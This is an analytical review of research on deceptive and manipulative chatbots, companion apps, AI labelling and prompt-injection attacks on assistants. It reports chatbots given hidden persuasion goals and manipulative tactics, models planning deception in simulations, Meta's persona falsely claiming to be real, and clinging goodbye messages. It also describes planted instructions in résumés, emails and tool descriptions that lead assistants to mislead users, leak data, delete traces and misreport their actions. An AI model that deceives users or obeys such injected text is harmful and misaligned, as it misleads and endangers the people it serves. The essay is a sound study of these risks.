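Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to make a real decision about how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants were told which kind of adviser to expect, and the chatbot had no hidden aim. People rated the chatbot far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation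 was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

Chatbots may still be able to influence real decisions. When they named a sum, the chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount, about £36, so there was little reason for donations to differ. The experiment does show that high ratings for an adviser are a poor sign that it changed what anyone did. People also judged an adviser, human or machine, less manipulative the more it seemed to agree with them. An adviser with a hidden aim could exploit this by agreeing with the user on everything except the point that matters to its operator.

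### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues combined hidden aims with decisions about real money in their nine studies of policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum of about $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, and divided it again. The researchers then gave them about a dollar that they could keep or stake on the strategy they had chosen. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. In the policy studies, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.

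One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and was instructed not to deceive or make things up. Another had the same goal but was instructed to use manipulative tactics, including fear, guilt and false promises. The comparison group read the one-sided information cards. The table below uses the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who had initially leaned the other way.

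| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots changed people's beliefs much more than what they did with their money. In finance, they raised the share of people who switched funds by almost 30 percentage points, but the share who staked their bonus by only 8 to 10. In the policy and health studies, the effect on money was not statistically significant. The finance result is also hard to interpret, because people staked the money on their own final strategy, and some may have been backing a plan that the chatbot had argued against. The relationship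 between belief and action also varied by country. On health and policy, participants in India were more willing to commit themselves than those in Britain and the United States, although fewer of them became firmer in their views.

Unlike Sabour and colleagues' experiment, this study had no neutral chatbot, and the cards were as one-sided as the conversation. The table therefore shows how much a biased conversation adds to a biased text, not how much harm a hidden goal does compared with honest advice.

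The strength of the cards also explains some of the differences between topics. Akbulut and colleagues describe the chatbot as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but it looked weak in health because it was compared with stronger cards. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users, and people found them unusually convincing. Among those who already leaned towards the promoted option, 58% became much firmer after reading the health cards, compared with 17% after reading the finance cards. With the tactic-using chatbot, the shares were 59% in health and 49% in finance, so by that measure it moved slightly more people in health.

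The conversations also differed. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on medical subjects made it stick closely to its brief.

The tactics again added little. In the policy studies, a second model acting as a judge found manipulative tactics in 30% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 9% of replies from the other, yet the two did about equally well on policy. The tactics made a clear difference only in a few places, mainly in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while blaming an outside group or casting doubt on other sources was associated with more. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, since a chatbot may use it when a person is already resisting.

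Given this evidence and Sabour and colleagues' result, banning a list of tactics is unlikely to do much good. A chatbot that avoids those tactics and has instructions not to lie can still influence users by choosing which facts to stress. Users don't know that it is choosing those facts on someone else's behalf.

### Telling people about the aim

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people get that knowledge during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject, such as managing money or protecting their data. The chatbot secretly pushed a harmful belief, for instance that investing more is good even when the risk is high. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive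 or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the tactic and the aim it might serve.

Without the warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. They also had a much lower opinion of the chatbot's intentions. Their willingness to act on its advice fell too, but by less.

The experiment tested the labels, the stated aim and the opening notice together, so it is unclear which of them caused the effect. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. Still, the effect is large, and it fits Levine's theory that people start to doubt someone when they see a motive to mislead.

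Even with the warnings on screen, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued with the content of the advice in 28% and did not resist at all in 41%. Arguing about content is a weak defence against a chatbot with a hidden aim, because the chatbot can answer each objection without saying anything false.

The warnings drew on the chatbot's own record of which tactic and aim it had chosen for each reply. That advantage would be hard to reproduce, because an operator who is hiding the aim will not share the record. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately. A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly more often than chance. As with the romance-baiting personas, the operator's instructions would be better evidence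 than the chat.

### Simulated victims

A program that could recognise when someone is being misled would not need the chatbot operator's cooperation. Building one requires more examples of serious deception than researchers can ethically collect from volunteers, so some researchers use language models to play the victims.

Wu, Gao and colleagues took this approach in *OpenDeception*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They wrote 50 scenarios based on real cases of deception and had models play both the deceiver and the user. They used one program, IntentNet, to detect intent to deceive in the deceiver's written reasoning, and another, TrustNet, to estimate how susceptible the user was at each point. They tested 11 language models and three reasoning models. With most models, the deceiver showed deceptive intent in more than 90% of the conversations in which it had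 a goal, and stronger models tended to be more deceptive.

That figure describes models in scenarios designed around deception. It shows that most of them will plan to mislead when a role and a goal call for it, which can be tested without human participants. The figure does not measure how often chatbots deceive their users in ordinary use, or how often the attempts succeed.

TrustNet's estimates are more doubtful because they concern people. The researchers trained it on comparisons between pairs of replies because numerical scores were unreliable. This training can teach a program which of two replies is more likely to win trust, but not how much trust a real person needs before acting on bad advice. The researchers also replayed a case adapted from a documented suicide linked to an AI system, and TrustNet gave warnings before trust reached a critical level. One case with a known outcome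 can't show how often it would raise a false alarm in a harmless conversation.

Models are often poor stand-ins for people. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the lottery decision as a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, while real participants without an adviser gave about a third. Simulated users can also change how the deceiver behaves. Akbulut and colleagues ran extra policy conversations in which a model played the participant, and the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30% to 65% with the explicit instruction and from 9% to 22% without it. They attribute this mainly to differences between real and simulated participants.

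Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on such predictions in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recorded 1,035 people's conversations with advisers, most of which had a hidden aim, and measured how much each person's belief changed. They then scored the conversations with methods from earlier research on manipulation and deception. Eight of the nine scores had no reliable relationship with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, explained about 2% of the variation. The amount of manipulative language in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes the user's mind.

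Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted and actual changes in belief had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, clearly better than chance. But the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points out of 100. Guessing the average change for everybody would have been almost as accurate, since the actual changes varied by about 22 points. Adding people's personality scores and backgrounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

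These models were given text that real people had written. A fully simulated conversation adds another source of error, because the model must predict what the person would have written. Simulation still lets researchers compare chatbots cheaply under identical conditions and explore dangers that no ethics board would let them try on volunteers. They could test whether TrustNet can recognise a susceptible person without deceiving anyone new, by running it on the conversations that Shen and colleagues have published and comparing its estimates with what those 1,035 people came to believe.

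## Companion chatbots, and whether knowing it is a machine protects people

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support through an invented character that a user can return to every day. Most companies that run them disclose somewhere that the character is a machine. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, shows that such a notice can do little to protect users.

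In March 2025, Wongbandue set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family. The conversation, about a thousand words in all, began when Wongbandue typed the letter "T", apparently by mistake, and the chatbot started flirting. He first treated it as a sister, told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and never asked for romance. It professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and offered to visit him that weekend. He suggested visiting it instead, and repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a New York address and a door code.

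Wongbandue had not fully recovered mentally from the stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife feared someone was luring him to the city to rob him, so she hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. On the evening of 25 March, he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a university car park, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. His family found the chats the day after his fall.

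A notice at the top of the Messenger chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, and beside her picture was a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Nobody knows whether Wongbandue read the notice. When he asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot contradicted the notice by saying she was.

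Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", referring to the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. After Reuters asked about the guidelines, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept those that allowed romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real and suggesting dates.

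The models in the week-long texting trial denied being AI because they had been instructed to pose as human. Horwitz reports no such instruction to Billie, only the lack of a rule against claiming to be real. Current and former employees told him that the guidelines reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping people engaged, and a false belief that Billie was a woman served that aim. Billie's claim to be real was therefore a deception, even though nobody at Meta can have wanted Wongbandue to travel to New York.

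### Banal deception

Media scholar Simone Natale uses "banal deception" for a milder and far more common illusion. In *Deceitful Media* (2021), he argues that designers build it into ordinary use by giving a program a name, a voice or a sense of humour. Users know that a voice assistant is software, but they go along with the pretence because it makes the assistant easier and more pleasant to use. They also add to the illusion themselves, for example by reading affection into a heart emoji. Banal deception can continue after users recognise it, unlike the fake profiles on Ashley Madison, which would have stopped working if customers had recognised them.

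Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), stress that a machine can deceive people in this way without intending to. The deception arises from the setting and from people's mental shortcuts, which designers can exploit. They surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The most common problems people reported were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). Calling these problems deception makes the term too broad, because an outdated answer is just an error unless someone gains from it.

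A reasonable objection is that companion chatbots do not deceive users who know what they are. A theatre audience can weep over a character's death without believing that anyone has died. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that users knew their conversations with AI were artificial but still attached emotional significance to them. Many companion chatbot users are probably no more deceived than the theatre audience, because being moved by a character does not mean holding a false belief.

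Someone who knows her companion is a program may still have false beliefs about it. She may think it will suffer if she leaves, that it keeps her secrets, or that it asks her to stay for her own good. If the company earns more because she believes any of this, it is deceiving her even though the chatbot is labeled as a machine.

People can also be only partly aware of a deception. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, who waited for her boyfriend Donnie to fly in. They had never met or spoken on the phone, and part of her knew that he would not come. He later wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and asked for money again. Donnie was a romance scammer's persona, not a companion app, but the case shows that attachment can last after belief weakens.

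### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising usually earn more when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

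On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, had none. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or pleaded that it was lonely. In others, it hinted that it had more to say or described grabbing the user's arm.

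In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots or with Flourish, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of them, and more often in long ones. If those rates applied to the five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative goodbye.

The audit also can't show that the companies planned these replies. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where users can write and share their own characters. Some users may have written a possessive boyfriend because they enjoy that kind of character in fiction. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a company can avoid them, whatever their origin.

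To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting such a reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
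|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. That multiple is large because people hardly ever stayed after a neutral reply, and even the most effective manipulative reply kept them only about 80 seconds longer. All participants were also told when to say goodbye, so some of those who stayed may not have wanted to leave.

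Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them, and did so politely in 43%. One person told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Everyone knew that Jessie was an AI, so these people were following the habits that Nass and Moon had described, and telling them that Jessie was a machine would have changed nothing.

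Whether these replies count as deception depends on what people believed. Someone who stays to tell a chatbot that it is being creepy has not been misled. The hint at "one more thing" is more plausibly deceptive, because it implies that the chatbot already has something to tell. A language model produces the "one more thing" only when the user asks for it.

The hint was also the most effective reply, and it did not raise people's intention to quit. The chatbot's complaint that they were leaving too soon had no clear effect on that intention, but the demand, the plea and the refusal all raised it. Customers' complaints would therefore discourage a company from using clinging or threatening replies, but not from using the hint. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

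### Other risks in companion apps

For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores and examined 30 of them in December 2025. A researcher signed up for each app, sent it the same nine messages and then tried to delete the account. Twenty of the 30 came from the most-reviewed tenth, so the results describe popular apps better than the market as a whole.

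Many apps collected intimate information. Of the 27 privacy policies the researchers found, 19 stated the company collects users' conversations, and nine stated it trains AI models on what users create or write. One app offered in-app currency to users who gave their height, weight and occupation. Tolan's makers describe its companions as friends, but its terms forbid users from entering personal data. Few people can follow such a rule while talking to a friend, particularly because people tend to share personal things with someone who has done the same.

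Several apps added features that made the companion seem more human. When users tried to close a chat, two apps displayed pleas to stay, suggesting that leaving would be "cruel" to the companion. Some sent phone notifications that looked like messages from the companion, and one advertised subscriptions in the companion's voice. Eight let users swipe through companions as on a dating app, and one listed how many kilometres away each companion was, which was false because a program has no physical distance from the user.

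Twelve apps rewarded frequent use with levels, some of them for "intimacy". One app sent a sexually explicit message that the researcher had not paid for. Fourteen could build a companion from a photograph. Some of these apps also generate nude or revealing images, which puts people who never use the apps at risk.

Most of the apps disclosed their use of AI poorly. The researcher saw a disclaimer in only 14 of the 30. In nine of those, it was at the top of the chat and scrolled out of view, as it had for Wongbandue. It stayed visible throughout in only two.

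It is less clear whether attachment to a companion harms people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship on Character.AI predicted lower well-being about a year later, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to a companion for that reason. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that avoids the second problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

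Attachment is also a poor sign that people enjoy the conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached, even as the conversations became less appealing over time.

### What an AI label changes

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test of a label on a persuasive chatbot. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, then a banner throughout it.

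Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also did not make people feel colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost nothing to what people knew.

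That explanation does not fit the results of Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with 95% of those who saw an AI label. The label changed what people believed about the author but did not make the argument less persuasive. The arguments moved opinion by about ten points on average, and the estimates rule out the label reducing that effect by more than about two points.

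However, the label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have offset some distrust, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. Older participants were a partial exception, responding less well to an AI label than to one naming a human expert. Both research teams cite Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations about conspiracy theories were similarly persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

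Earlier results were more mixed. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In other experiments, labels lowered people's opinion of the source but not their willingness to use the advice. *From AI labels to trust* similarly reports that a label made videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change trust. The author's identity may matter so little because people can judge an argument on its content.

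Whether the other party is a person or a machine should matter more in a friendship. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. Either a language model or a person had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers varied whether they described the partner as human or AI.

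On a nine-point scale, closeness averaged 4.17 when students thought their partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI. More than half of this gap existed before the personal questions began. During the exchange, closeness grew by about 1.2 points with a supposed human and 1.0 with a supposed AI. Thinking their partner was an AI made students start out more distant and write shorter answers, but it barely slowed the growth of closeness.

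The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is weak, because the label's effect on the AI's advantage was not statistically significant. The students also never had a live conversation, and 15 minutes reveals little about a companion someone talks to for months.

Labels also affect how people respond to empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* cites an experiment in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. As its title indicates, people offered a choice often preferred a human's empathy even though they rated the AI's more highly. Disclosure lets people make that choice, which is a reason to disclose even if doing so has no effect on persuasion.

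Repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot is not human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) describes an opinion article by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage people to confide, or make an isolated person feel even more alone. Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote less to a supposed AI, but those students, unlike companion users, had not sought one out. The risk is plausible, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo offer no experiment showing that reminders cause harm, and they call for more research.

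### Disclosing the aim

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label and were also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that it was doing so. The card quoted part of those instructions. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as without any disclosure. People argued back more in their heads and felt the chatbot was more manipulative. They didn't leave sooner, so the smaller effect was not due to a shorter conversation.

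This agrees with Levine's theory and with the experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which warnings about a chatbot's tactics and aims greatly reduced its influence. But half the persuasive effect remained after people had read exactly what the chatbot was trying to do. The card also combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, so it is unclear which mattered most. People might also stop noticing such cards if they saw them every day.

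For a companion app, the equivalent disclosure would tell users that the company earns more when they stay, and that the character's pleas serve that purpose. The experiment on political arguments does not show whether this would work on someone who is fond of the character. It also would not help against a company that lies about its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest modeling them on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain any targeting. Disclosure has a drawback for organizations that use chatbots honestly, such as health agencies, because disclosing the aim also made people think less of the campaign behind it.

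### The laws now in force

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The law does not prescribe a particular design.

Since 1 July 2019, California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, has forbidden using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Senate Bill 243 has required companion chatbots to carry a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. New York requires a notice for adults as well as minors, at the start of a conversation and every three hours,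 as Horwitz reported.

These rules would have given Wongbandue only limited protection. A thousand-word conversation can easily end before the first three-hourly reminder. A reasonable-person test is least useful to someone whose judgement is impaired, and a notice at the start does little good if the chatbot later contradicts it. His daughter objected to the chatbot's answers, not the label. She thought he would probably not have believed in a woman in New York if the chatbot had not told him it was real. Requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human would address this. People would get the truth when they have doubts, without any burden on users who already know.

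### Fraudsters who ignore the rules

A romance scammer will not label his agent as AI, because the label would end the fraud. That is a strong reason not to rely on disclosure laws against criminals, especially those who run open models from another country. The case for having such laws is less affected, because many companion chatbots come from companies, such as Meta, that can comply. These companies have a public address, an app store listing and a bank account, so a regulator can find them if they don't.

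Disclosure laws can also make some frauds easier to punish. The Chinese studio that used Claude to play the members of its dating apps sold coins to people who thought they were writing to humans. If any of those customers were in California, the state's bot law appears to prohibit this. A regulator would have to show that the studio concealed the bots to make sales, but not that any persona had tricked someone into a fake investment.

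The label experiments may underestimate the effect of disclosure in a case like the dating apps. People can learn that a political argument comes from an AI and still find it convincing, because the source is a side issue. The apps' customers were paying for contact with a person, and with an effective label they would have known that most of the profiles could not provide it.

Widespread labelling could help the fraudsters who evade it. If people get used to seeing a notice on legitimate chatbots, they may take a missing notice as evidence that they are talking to a human. A disclosure rule therefore needs a way to detect unlabelled chatbots, which ordinary users cannot reliably do from the conversation alone.

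## Assistants turned against their own users

In agent-mediated deception, an attacker corrupts a person's own AI assistant, which then misleads the user while doing the normal work she asked it to help with. The deception needs neither a false persona nor a company with a hidden aim.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice. They had 303 people, mostly well educated and used to AI, do realistic tasks with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they had set the assistant up to fail.

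### What users take for granted

Li and colleagues argue that anyone who hands work to an assistant assumes that it reads genuine information, remembers correctly and acts faithfully. Each of their nine tasks broke one of these assumptions.

In five tasks, the assistant read material that had been tampered with. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in web pages, emails or files. In one task, a tampered questionnaire led the assistant to report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.

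Three tasks involved memory. In one, a false guide in the assistant's reference library led it to recommend malicious software with a name similar to a genuine product's. In another, an email got the assistant to send out personal details from the inbox and then delete the evidence. In the third, the assistant mixed up two errands and mentioned the user's heart surgery in a flight booking. This was a breach of privacy but not really a deception, because nobody gained from a false belief.

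In the last task, someone had tampered with the description of a ride-booking tool, so the assistant added $10 to a competitor's fare and presented the result as a fair comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports a public competition to attack AI agents, includes a more blatant scenario. A user asks for a five-star product review, and the attacker directs the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted the five-star one. A user who relies on the assistant's report would have no reason to check the posted review.

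### A résumé that recommends its own author

In the hiring task, the participant plays a manager choosing the best candidate for a job, with a job description, a set of résumés in ordinary PDF files, and the assistant. One file contains text that the assistant can read but a person cannot see. The hidden text exaggerates the candidate's qualifications, including one that the job description stresses.

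The manager sees nothing odd when she asks who the best candidate is. The assistant recommends someone and gives reasons that fit the job. If she opened that résumé, she could see that the visible text doesn't support the praise. But she gave the assistant the job of reading résumés, and reading them herself would remove most of the benefit. Asking the assistant to explain its choice may not help, because it could repeat the planted claims.

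### What people noticed

Each participant did three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The researchers then asked whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed "unusual or questionable". They counted an attack as perceived if the answer was "yes" or "unsure", and as correctly identified only if the person could also describe roughly what had happened. Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the correct identification rate was 2.7%.

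These figures are shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of people. Its tables list 183 people in this group, who did 549 tasks in total, and the percentages match 47 perceived attacks and 15 identified ones. Across the whole experiment, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

Even 8.6% may be too high, because the experiment had no comparison group with an uncorrupted assistant, and some people would presumably answer "unsure" about good work. The 2.7% figure is more reliable, since few people would correctly describe an attack by luck.

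Neither figure measures how many people were deceived. The researchers measured what people noticed, not whom they hired, and a manager who missed the hidden text could still choose another candidate because she preferred his experience. The manipulation was also much easier to notice in some tasks than in others. Anyone could see the odd foreign spelling in a corrupted cover letter, but the email assistant had deleted its traces, and a user could catch the false fare only by looking up the price elsewhere.

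Li and colleagues also report that people knew which tasks were risky but were no more careful in them. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, in the sample questionnaire this rating comes just after the attack is revealed, so participants may have recognised the danger only once it was described to them.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the study with a newer assistant. In the researchers' checks, the attacks worked at least 93% of the time on six models, all now old. Newer models may resist more of the attacks, which would protect users but not make them better at noticing the ones that succeed.

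*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, tested whether people caught planted mistakes rather than attacks. Thirty-six people used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a defect the automatic checks missed. They were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

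### Whether experts do worse

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, IT and coding professionals perceived attacks less often than other participants (6.8% versus 9.6% in the group that saw only the general notice). None of the professionals noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an assistant's output but assume it reached the result honestly.

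The evidence for a paradox is weak. The paper gives no statistical test of the gap. The percentages correspond to 14 perceived attacks in 207 tasks for professionals and 33 in 342 for the others, and a difference that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result for the software package probably depends on about three people. Only participants with relevant backgrounds did the coding tasks, so the "general users" in those tasks may have been fairly experienced too.

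Education seems to provide stronger support, but the result is hard to trust until the researchers explain a discrepancy in their figures. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Those percentages imply only 75 perceived attacks in the whole experiment, whereas the results for the different warnings add up to 128. The lower total can't be right if 85 people each noticed at least one attack. An advanced degree also doesn't imply expertise in software, since it may be in an unrelated field such as history.

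Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people in which an AI that gave recommendations led users to settle for weaker evidence, and experts were as susceptible as novices.

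These results are compatible. Programming skill helps people find mistakes that are visible in the code. It helps much less when the code or recommendation looks competent and the problem is its source. Expertise therefore doesn't protect people from every deception, but there is little reason to think it makes them more vulnerable.

### Six ways of missing an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that led people to miss attacks:

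- **Tunnelling.** People concentrate on finishing the task and have no attention left for anything else.
- **Partial checking.** They check the first few results and, if those are right, trust the rest.
- **Usefulness first.** They see a risk but accept it because the assistant saves so much work.
- **Reassurance from openness.** They take a warning as a sign that the system is well designed.
- **Deference.** They assume that an assistant that performs well must also be safe.
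- **Fading vigilance.** They check less as good experiences add up.

The researchers argue that the patterns build on each other, starting with an impressive result and ending with people handing over their judgement entirely. This is plausible, but their evidence is remarks from different people after a single short session, and they did not follow anyone from one stage to the next.

The coding experiment provides behavioural evidence for two of the patterns. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people did some checking beyond what the researchers required, but in 23 of those the extra checking was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. Only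 six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Li and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the assistant less during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. The researchers treat low trust as a predictor of noticing attacks, but they measured it with a questionnaire after the task, so noticing something strange may have lowered participants' trust. Participants' confidence beforehand in their ability to spot problems made no difference.

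### Warnings that reassure

The experiment compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a notice at the start, much like a cookie banner. Another saw a small icon and reminder beside every reply. The third saw a dialog when the assistant produced suspicious output, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

Only 24% of the first group remembered seeing the notice. People perceived 20% of attacks with the constant reminder and 25% with the interrupting alert. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. The alert's effect depended heavily on the task.

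| Attacks perceived | Notice at the start | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Each figure for the alert is based on only about 20 people. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone can reread a letter in a minute but needs much longer to verify fares or work out what happened in an inbox. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to break people's concentration and give them something easy to check.

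The comparison between warnings also has a flaw. The paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results fit groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people were not equally likely to get each warning, the groups may have differed in other ways.

Some warnings had the opposite of the intended effect. People who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted AI systems more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The alert had appeared because something was wrong, but people took comfort from its existence.

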